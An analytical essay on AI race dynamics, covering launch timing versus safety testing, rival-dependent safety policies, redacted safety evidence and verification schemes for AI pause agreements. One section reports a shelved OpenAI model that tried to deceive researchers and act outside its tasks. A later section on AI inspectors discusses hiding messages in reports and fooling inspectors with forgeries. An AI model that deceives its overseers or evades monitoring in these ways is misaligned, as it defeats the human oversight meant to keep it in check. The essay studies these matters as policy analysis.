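|---|---|---|
| 40 | none | 4.5 weeks |
| 15 | 8.4 weeks | 7.2 weeks |

In the first row, the company is so afraid of launching second that it releases its model at once unless it knows its rival's launch date. If it learns from a forecast that the rival will launch in week eight, it can test for seven weeks and still launch first.

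In the second row, a company that doesn't know its rival's launch date plans to test for six weeks, but extends this to the full ten weeks if the rival launches before then. A company that knows the date lets the rival go first only if the launch is less than four weeks away. Otherwise, it launches just ahead of the rival. On average, it tests for less time than it would without the forecast.

A forecast is therefore most likely to lengthen testing when a company is already rushing because of fear, and more likely to shorten it when the company would otherwise have been patient. In both rows, the company itself does better on average if it knows the date.

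But the rival may also be watching, and if it sees the company's new date, it can move its own launch to the day before. The company can respond in the same way, and these moves can eliminate the weeks of testing that the forecast seemed to allow.

### When both sides keep their progress secret

*Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) examines how secrecy affects such a contest. In its model, two firms each work on an invention, which improves at random times and by random amounts. Both pay for research until one patents what it has, and the firm that patents first gains more. Each firm knows only its own progress and that the other has not yet patented.

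The longer the race goes on without a patent, the more improvements the rival has probably made, so each firm becomes more afraid of losing and more willing to patent a less valuable invention. Early in the race, both firms wait for a much more valuable invention, because a rival that has only just started is unlikely to be ready to patent.

Late in the race, each firm assumes that its rival will patent after one more improvement. Suppose coming second is worth nothing, research costs little, delay does little harm, and an improvement adds 2 to an invention's value on average. The next improvement is equally likely to go to either firm. If a firm with an invention worth 2 waits, it is therefore as likely to gain about 2 as to lose 2. Under Hopenhayn and Squintani's formula, both firms would therefore patent once their inventions are worth about 2.

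If progress is public, the firms don't wait for better inventions, even at the start. In the same example, the race ends by the time the two inventions are worth more than about 2 on average. A firm that sees its rival is close to patenting will patent slightly earlier. The rival expects this and patents earlier still. Secrecy slows this process because neither firm knows whether the other is close. Hopenhayn and Squintani conclude that leaks may lead firms to patent less economically important inventions.

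In the public version, both firms also act at the same moment, since neither gains by waiting once the other is about to patent. They may do this even if each would have preferred to wait if the other had. A widely believed forecast that two AI companies were about to launch could therefore help cause both launches.

Openness has a different effect if the firms are not competing. Hopenhayn and Squintani consider a team that pools the two firms' knowledge and maximises their joint profit. Late in the race, the team would keep working in situations where competing firms would patent. So the combination of shared knowledge and competition causes the early patents.

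We can't use the model to estimate how much testing AI companies skip, because it doesn't include safety testing and ends with the first patent. AI companies, by contrast, release one model after another, and a launch doesn't stop a rival from selling a similar product.

Companies can also announce a model before fully releasing it. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 but at first gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. It opened the model to everyone on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). An early announcement can win attention while testing continues, but rivals also learn what is coming.

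### Same-day launches and a "code red"

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and Google DeepMind presented Genie 3, which generates interactive virtual worlds. Some clusters like this would happen by chance, even if companies weren't reacting to each other. If three companies each made twelve releases a year on random working days, there would be a more than 80% chance that at least two of them shared a release day at least once that year. Companies may also choose the same week because of a conference, or because new chips have become available to all of them.

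The evidence is better for 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other. TechCrunch reported that both companies had planned to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time and that Anthropic moved its launch forward by 15 minutes. If so, competition probably affected the time of Anthropic's launch, but 15 minutes makes no difference to safety testing. TechCrunch did not explain why both companies had chosen that day.

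OpenAI's response to Gemini 3 is the clearest case of a rival's release changing a company's plans. Google launched Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. About two weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a "code red" memo to focus on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had asked for more time to improve the model.

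Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that GPT-5.2 had been in development for a long time, and that the code red had helped but was not the reason the model came out that week. The memo, which also delayed several other products, is strong evidence that Google's progress changed OpenAI's priorities. There is weaker evidence that Google's progress changed the launch date, and none of these accounts shows that OpenAI cut safety tests.

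Reports about testing point to general pressure rather than to any single launch. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had days to assess OpenAI's newest models, compared with months previously. People familiar with the work blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automated tests can do more in a week than people can, so we can't tell from the number of days alone how much the quality of testing fell. The testers could judge that better than outsiders, but the newspaper did not name them, and they may have seen only part of the process.

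No study appears to have measured whether a rival's release shortens testing. Researchers would need records that companies rarely publish, showing each model's planned release date, when testers received the model, what they had planned to test and what they had to drop. With those records, they could compare models that faced an unexpected rival launch with similar models that didn't.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a tabletop game in which teams represent governments and technology companies. Races between companies usually emerged, and players often stressed safety to governments but gave it a lower priority inside their own company. These findings come from the recollections of three people who ran the games. The game was also designed to resemble a race, so it is better evidence of how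 players respond to a race than of how real companies schedule tests.

### Google's four models in seven weeks

By autumn 2026, Google had reason to hurry. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September and two more GPT-6 models later that month. TechRadar's *‘I also want to feel the frontier’* described Gemini users who had begun to doubt that Google's next top model would ever appear. Google then launched Argon at the end of September, Carbon at the end of October, and Hydrogen and Neon in mid-November. Neon came out on 18 November, shortly after GPT-6.2.

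These dates fit the theory that Google was reacting to its rivals, but they also fit a company releasing a whole family of models after a long delay. Argon arrived nearly a year after Gemini 3, and Google released no new flagship generation in between, though it had good reason to answer OpenAI and Anthropic with one. Mills cites an earlier report that poor morale at Google DeepMind was partly to blame for the delay. A company may want to respond to a rival's launch before its next model is ready.

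字母榜 reports that members of Google's AI team joked that they were hurrying so they would have time to play the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI*. The joke suggests that staff felt rushed, but not that OpenAI was the cause. An internal schedule showing that Google moved Neon's date after learning about GPT-6.2 would be much stronger evidence.

### Two companies that waited

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. In internal tests, it had tried to deceive researchers and to do things outside its assigned tasks. Google unveiled Argon two days after OpenAI confirmed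 the decision.

OpenAI therefore gave up a launch while its rivals were moving fast. But it already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, so it lost an upgrade rather than its place in the market. In the worked example, its loss from launching second was probably small. A company with nothing competitive to sell might have decided differently.

Anthropic delayed a model at an earlier stage, before pretraining, which is the first and largest stage of training. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also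 moved more than 100 technical employees away from work that advances its most capable models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company could extend the delay if it had not made enough progress on safety by January.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause. Investors may have cared less about the lost weeks than a preemption game would suggest, or they may have expected the extra work to prevent a more expensive failure. One day's share price isn't enough evidence to tell these explanations apart.

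The announcement also helps rivals forecast. If they believe it, they know that Anthropic's next generation has been delayed by at least six weeks. They could use that time for testing, as in the first row of the table, or to get further ahead.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some companies account for competitors in their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks from its models, has since April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

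The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards prevent less harm if criminals can already use a rival's less protected system. Anthropic had given a similar reason in its 2024 policy, which said it might lower its safeguards if another developer's conduct made Anthropic's own contribution to the risk small. In Tan's model of a race to deploy AGI, the danger likewise stops affecting a company's decision once the company is sure its rival will go ahead anyway.

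The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus replied that competitive pressure, not safety, was driving OpenAI's decisions. The clause also leaves OpenAI to judge whether its conditions have been met. And a second poorly protected system still adds some risk, because criminals could turn to it if the first developer fixed or withdrew its model.

OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released a system, so a forecast that a rival was about to release a dangerous model would not trigger it. Outsiders can at least see a release, but they would find it harder to check whether the rival's safeguards were comparable.

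Anthropic made a broader change in February 2026, when it revised its policy to drop a commitment to pause training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. That commitment had applied regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company argued that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

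Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told Time that the change was evidence that society was not prepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that alarmed people.

According to Time, Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. To apply that test, they have to estimate how good their rivals' unreleased models are. If they wrongly believe that a competitor has a better one, they may conclude that the promise doesn't apply. Better intelligence about competitors could correct that mistake, but it could also show that a rival really is ahead, in which case the promise wouldn't require a delay.

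Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next model, so the new policy did not prevent it from acting alone. But rivals could plan around a fixed commitment more easily than around decisions Anthropic's leaders make case by case.

### When disclosure could speed up rivals

The same competition makes some safety evidence hard to publish. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development.

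Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these figures. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

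Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the question. METR notes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. But outside experts could have tested those interpretations and perhaps found others.

The redactions may stop rivals from copying Anthropic's methods, but they don't hide how fast it is moving. Suppose a competitor had estimated from Anthropic's earlier pace that the company would need a year for a certain improvement. After reading that Anthropic now works twice as fast, the competitor would expect the improvement in about six months. It would have a reason to hurry without learning how Anthropic sped up. But governments and the public need the same finding to judge the danger.

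Small differences in wording can also matter. In August 2026 Anthropic published a document saying that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

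In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have had less reason to suspect this.

A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full assessment. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December 2026. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. White called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

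The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that this reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He accepted the case against publishing commercially sensitive material but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

White described the missing information as both commercially sensitive and likely to speed up other developers. A method that makes AI research faster can fit both descriptions, so the redactions protect Anthropic's lead while slowing its competitors. Outsiders can't tell which evidence Anthropic would still withhold if it had no commercial reason to.

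## What would make shared information calm rivals instead of alarming them?

Shared information can calm rivals only if it supports a promise that each side can check and neither would gain by breaking. Checking can be dangerous, because the information that proves a country is keeping a promise about weapons may also show an enemy where to attack. Anthropic faced a less dangerous version of this problem when it withheld evidence from the public, partly because its competitors would have read it too. Sharing information also doesn't solve the commitment problem, which is that a side may later gain by breaking its promise.

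### Inspections that reveal too much

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals so seldom agree to spend less. Two countries that disarmed equally could save money and keep the same balance of power. Fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why such agreements are rare, because a country can let inspectors in.

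In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a country was arming, the two sides could always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the rival would see any build-up at once and respond as it would have without a deal, so a country that cheated would gain nothing and lose the savings from the deal.

Real inspectors also learn things besides whether a rival is arming. Suppose rivals A and B are dividing a good worth 1, and a deal would give A 0.45 and B 0.55 if B doesn't arm. Arming secretly would get B 0.7 if it succeeds and 0.4 if A catches it, so B keeps the deal only if A has at least a 50% chance of catching it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

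Their security requirement, by contrast, limits how much inspectors can learn. Before any inspections, A could expect 0.4 from attacking. B could expect 0.5 from expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If the inspectors learn enough about B's defences to raise the value of an attack to 0.45, the deal still suits both sides. If they learn enough to raise it to 0.55, no deal can satisfy both, because A and B together need 1.05 to stay peaceful and there is only 1 to divide.

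Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after 1991 because it expected the United States to use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without them. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside, and the superpowers accepted inspections only when they thought the security risk was fairly small.

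The trade-off is milder when the activity is large, slow and separate from other secrets. A few big plants produce the material for nuclear bombs, and inspectors can watch them without touring military bases. Building a bomb from that material takes much less space and could happen at many bases, so a ban on that step would need far more intrusive inspections.

### Why AI is a hard case

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control. The same model can plan deliveries for a shop or supplies for an army, and AI is spreading through civilian and military life. To check that a country wasn't using AI for a banned military purpose, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, training data and plans for using them. That would expose commercial as well as military secrets.

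Vaynman and Volpe would therefore try to keep AI-enabled weapons easy to tell apart from civilian products, rather than try to control AI itself. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would set common standards for military AI, such as separate hardware, isolated networks or a verifiable digital watermark. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the standards to buy its military technology. The United States and the Soviet Union have created such a difference by choice before. Their long-range missiles and space rockets once had similar launch sites, but by the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the space rockets still stood above ground.

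Companies might join for commercial reasons. The American chemical industry supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because it could have lost $600 million a year in sales if shut out of regulated markets. Governments are also large customers for AI and could choose to buy only from companies that met the standards.

A watermark identifies only systems whose owners chose to mark them. A government that wanted to disguise a military system would leave the mark off, and inspectors would have to search civilian systems again. Vaynman and Volpe accept that states will be tempted to cheat. They think a cartel is possible only if a secret lead would be short and bring a limited advantage, and if the first country to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals. An accurate forecast that AGI would bring a decisive advantage would therefore undermine the cartel.

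### A mediator who keeps secrets

Rivals could also give their secrets to a third party that passes on only part of what it learns. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, compare mediators, who can only recommend a settlement, with arbitrators, who can enforce one. They find that a mediator can prevent as many wars as an arbitrator, provided it doesn't let a strong side know for certain that its rival is weak.

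In this example, as in the earlier one of two armies, each side is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong side beats a weak one 80% of the time, and equal sides have even chances. Each side now loses 0.12 by fighting, whoever wins, so war is worth 0.68 to a strong side if its rival is weak and 0.38 if its rival is strong. Each side privately tells the mediator how strong it is, and the mediator follows rules that both sides know in advance.

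| What the mediator hears | What it recommends |
|---|---|
| Both sides are weak | An equal split |
| One is strong and one is weak | An equal split two times in nine; otherwise 0.68 for the strong side |
| Both sides are strong | An equal split one time in three; otherwise nothing, and they fight |

A strong side that receives a recommendation of an equal split can't tell whether its rival is strong or weak. It puts the chance that the rival is weak at 40%, so fighting is worth 0.5 on average, the same as the split, and it accepts. The mediator has to let some pairs of strong rivals fight because weak sides would otherwise all claim to be strong. Neither side then gains by lying, and the overall chance of war is about 17%. If the mediator told both sides everything it heard, no strong side would accept half from a rival it knew to be weak. The mediator would have to let more strong pairs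 fight to deter lying, and the chance of war would rise to about 21%.

The improvement is modest in this example. Hörner and colleagues find that mediation does better than direct talks when the conflict is intense or the two sides are very unsure of each other's strength. Mediation also depends on confidentiality. If a strong side could hack the mediator or bribe its staff, it would learn when its rival was weak, and weak sides would stop telling the truth. This kind of mediator addresses only private information, so it can't stop a rising state from demanding more once it has grown stronger.

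### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, look for a way to do without a mediator. In their main example, one country doesn't know whether its rival's army is strong or weak. The rival could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point.

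Suppose the first country gains 0.1 from a sneak attack on the right place and loses 0.15 from an attack on the wrong one. It won't attack if it has only even odds of guessing right, because it would lose 0.025 on average. But it will attack once its inspectors have found the weak point. The rival therefore keeps the inspectors out, even though proof of its strength might have prevented a war.

The two countries could escape this trap if each could make its disclosure depend on the other's commitments. The rival would then reveal its information only to a country already bound not to exploit the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this kind of conditional disclosure lets the two sides reach any efficient outcome that leaves each at least as well off as it could secure if the other tried to punish it.

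The devices have to avoid an endless loop in which each side waits to see what the other will do. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each side acts through a computer program that can simulate the other's program. Most of the time, the program cooperates only if the simulation shows the other cooperating. With a small probability, it cooperates without checking further, which ends the chain of simulations. A side that cheats can exploit those occasions, but if they happen 1% of the time, it gains at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

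Neither governments nor AI systems can currently do this, as DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge. A country that published its program would have to prove that the program controlled its decisions. A president could show a rival an AI adviser bound never to recommend a sneak attack, then order one anyway. The program's code might also reveal the secrets it was supposed to protect.

### Restraint by the leader

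If one country is likely to get far ahead in AI, it could try to convince its rivals that it won't use its lead to destroy them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might do this. It could send costly signals, for example by staking its reputation on a public promise. It could also offer what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten another country's survival.

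Costly signals have two problems. Breaking a promise might seriously harm a country today but do it little harm once AI has made it far richer and more powerful, so an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it had its advantage. A sincere government may also be replaced, or change its mind once it could dominate. Foreclosure guarantees would avoid both problems if they worked, but some depend on technology that doesn't exist, and a rival would have to inspect them closely enough to trust them.

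But the United States might not need to remove all doubt. A rival has reason to fear American AI only if a decisive advantage is possible, the United States is on course to get one, and it would use that advantage ruthlessly. Suppose Chinese leaders put the chances of these at 80%, 70% and 70%, each assuming the ones before it are true. The chance of all three is then 39%, which is above the 33% threshold for attacking in the earlier sabotage example. If American restraint cuts the last figure from 70% to 50%, the chance of all three falls to 28% and China holds back.

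Better forecasting could undo the calming effect of American restraint. If an AI adviser convinced Chinese leaders that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States would soon have one, the danger would be 50% even with the same show of restraint. Patell and Guest accept that restraint is hardest to make credible when a rival is certain that the United States alone will get powerful new capabilities. It is easier when the rival is unsure, or when it expects the American lead to be temporary, because the promise then has to last only until the rival catches up.

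### A pause with a time limit

The United States and China could instead agree to stop advancing AI for a time. Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have them pause in 2035 and restart in 2040, with inspectors counting chips and auditing data centres. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models whether such a pause could last.

In Gan's main example, the leader is six months ahead when both countries stop. A follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to catch up, because it has been learning mostly from the leader's advances and would have less to learn from them as the gap closed. The leader would therefore have 12 months to discover the cheating and restart.

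But computing power keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months in the example. The later the follower starts to cheat, the more computing power it has and the faster it catches up. So as the pause goes on, the leader has less time to respond, even though its visible lead hasn't changed.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1 if its rival finds out in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32%. With less time to respond, inspectors have to work harder to keep that chance at 32%, which further reduces both countries' payoffs. Neither will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, its gain from the agreement.

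| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring | Can the agreement last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months. Gan also calculates how the limit moves when one feature of the example changes.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
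|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

The 31.8-month figure marks where the model stops applying, not where cooperation fails. The pause in the example is due to end after 36 months, so a follower that started cheating after month 31.8 would not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. Better AI monitoring could help in the same way as cheaper inspections if it found secret projects faster for the same money.

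Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, and took the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's scenario, so these dates are not forecasts. The model also assumes that inspectors never make false accusations. When Gan instead uses the scenario's much higher risks of catastrophe, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader's threat to restart the race isn't credible, because the race is so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheating rival get ahead.

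With just enough monitoring to deter cheating by making it unprofitable, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that feared losing its independence would probably want better protection, and would have to pay for much more monitoring.

The general point is more reliable than the dates. If computing power grows during a pause, an agreement that was safe when signed can become unsafe without either side breaking it. Negotiators could limit that growth as well, or require faster inspections each year.

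### What exists in late 2026

Slowing down has some support inside the industry. In September 2026 Amodei called for pacing, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon backed the idea. An open letter with over 1,300 signatures from computer scientists asked the US government to back international work on the tools that pacing would need. Without such tools, no company could be sure that its rivals had slowed down, particularly if they kept their newest models hidden. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the leading companies.

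One basic tool is a measure of how advanced a model is. Computing power is a candidate because inspectors can count chips, but in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 computing operations to train, so a treaty that covered only training runs above that size would have missed them. Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so limits on chips could slow progress even if counting chips is a poor way to measure it.

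This also makes Gan's problem worse. In the model, a secret project speeds up during a pause because it has more chips. If researchers also found better algorithms during the pause, perhaps while doing permitted safety work, the secret project could catch up even sooner.

Outside evaluators have begun to work inside two of the leading AI companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, though the redactions in METR's recent assessment hid much of the key evidence. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

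OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements resemble mediation, since the evaluators see secrets and report only conclusions. METR has agreements with both companies, so in principle it could tell each whether the other was keeping to an agreed pace without revealing how its models work. Neither company has announced such a role for METR, and the two have not agreed on a pace. Both companies are also American, and a Chinese government that doubted American intentions would have little reason to rely on evaluators that American companies had chosen and whose reports those companies could redact.

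### Could AI do the inspecting?

An AI inspector could ease the trade-off between transparency and security, because it could read everything in a data centre and report only whether the owner was keeping the agreement. The owner could erase it after each visit, so unlike a human inspector, it would not remember what it had seen. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest something similar for AI systems that negotiate with each other. Copies of the two systems would examine each other inside a secure box, which would delete its contents if either copy tried to send out information that the other side had refused to disclose.

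Two governments, A and B, could divide control. A would supply the inspector, so it could trust the inspector's judgment. B would run the box and control what left it, so it could be confident of keeping its secrets. The inspector's report would have to be very limited, because if A could choose its own yes-or-no questions, 20 answers would be enough to pick out one building from a million. So the two sides would need to fix the question in advance, for example whether any training run had exceeded the agreed limit.

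B could still deceive the inspector by showing it false records or hiding a second data centre. With the inspector on B's premises, B might also test forgeries on it until one passed. A would need evidence harder to fake, such as chip counts and electricity measurements, and those checks would bring back some of the intrusion the AI was meant to avoid.

B would also have doubts about the inspector, because A might have trained it to hide a message in its report or to accuse B falsely when that suited A. B couldn't rule this out by reading the inspector's code. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that an AI system's commitments may be buried in the many numbers of a neural network, and that separately trained systems may be unable to interpret each other's commitments. The developers might have to work together from the start, which would require some of the trust that the inspector was supposed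 to replace.

Accidental false alarms would also be a problem. Suppose each country's inspector wrongly reports a violation in 1% of months. Over a three-year pause, the chance of at least one false accusation would be about 52%. The accused country couldn't easily prove its innocence, because the evidence would be locked inside the box, and its rival would have to decide whether to restart the race based on a machine's report. The two sides could agree in advance that an alarm would only trigger a visit by human inspectors. That would make a false alarm less dangerous, but it would use up some of the time left to respond to a real one.
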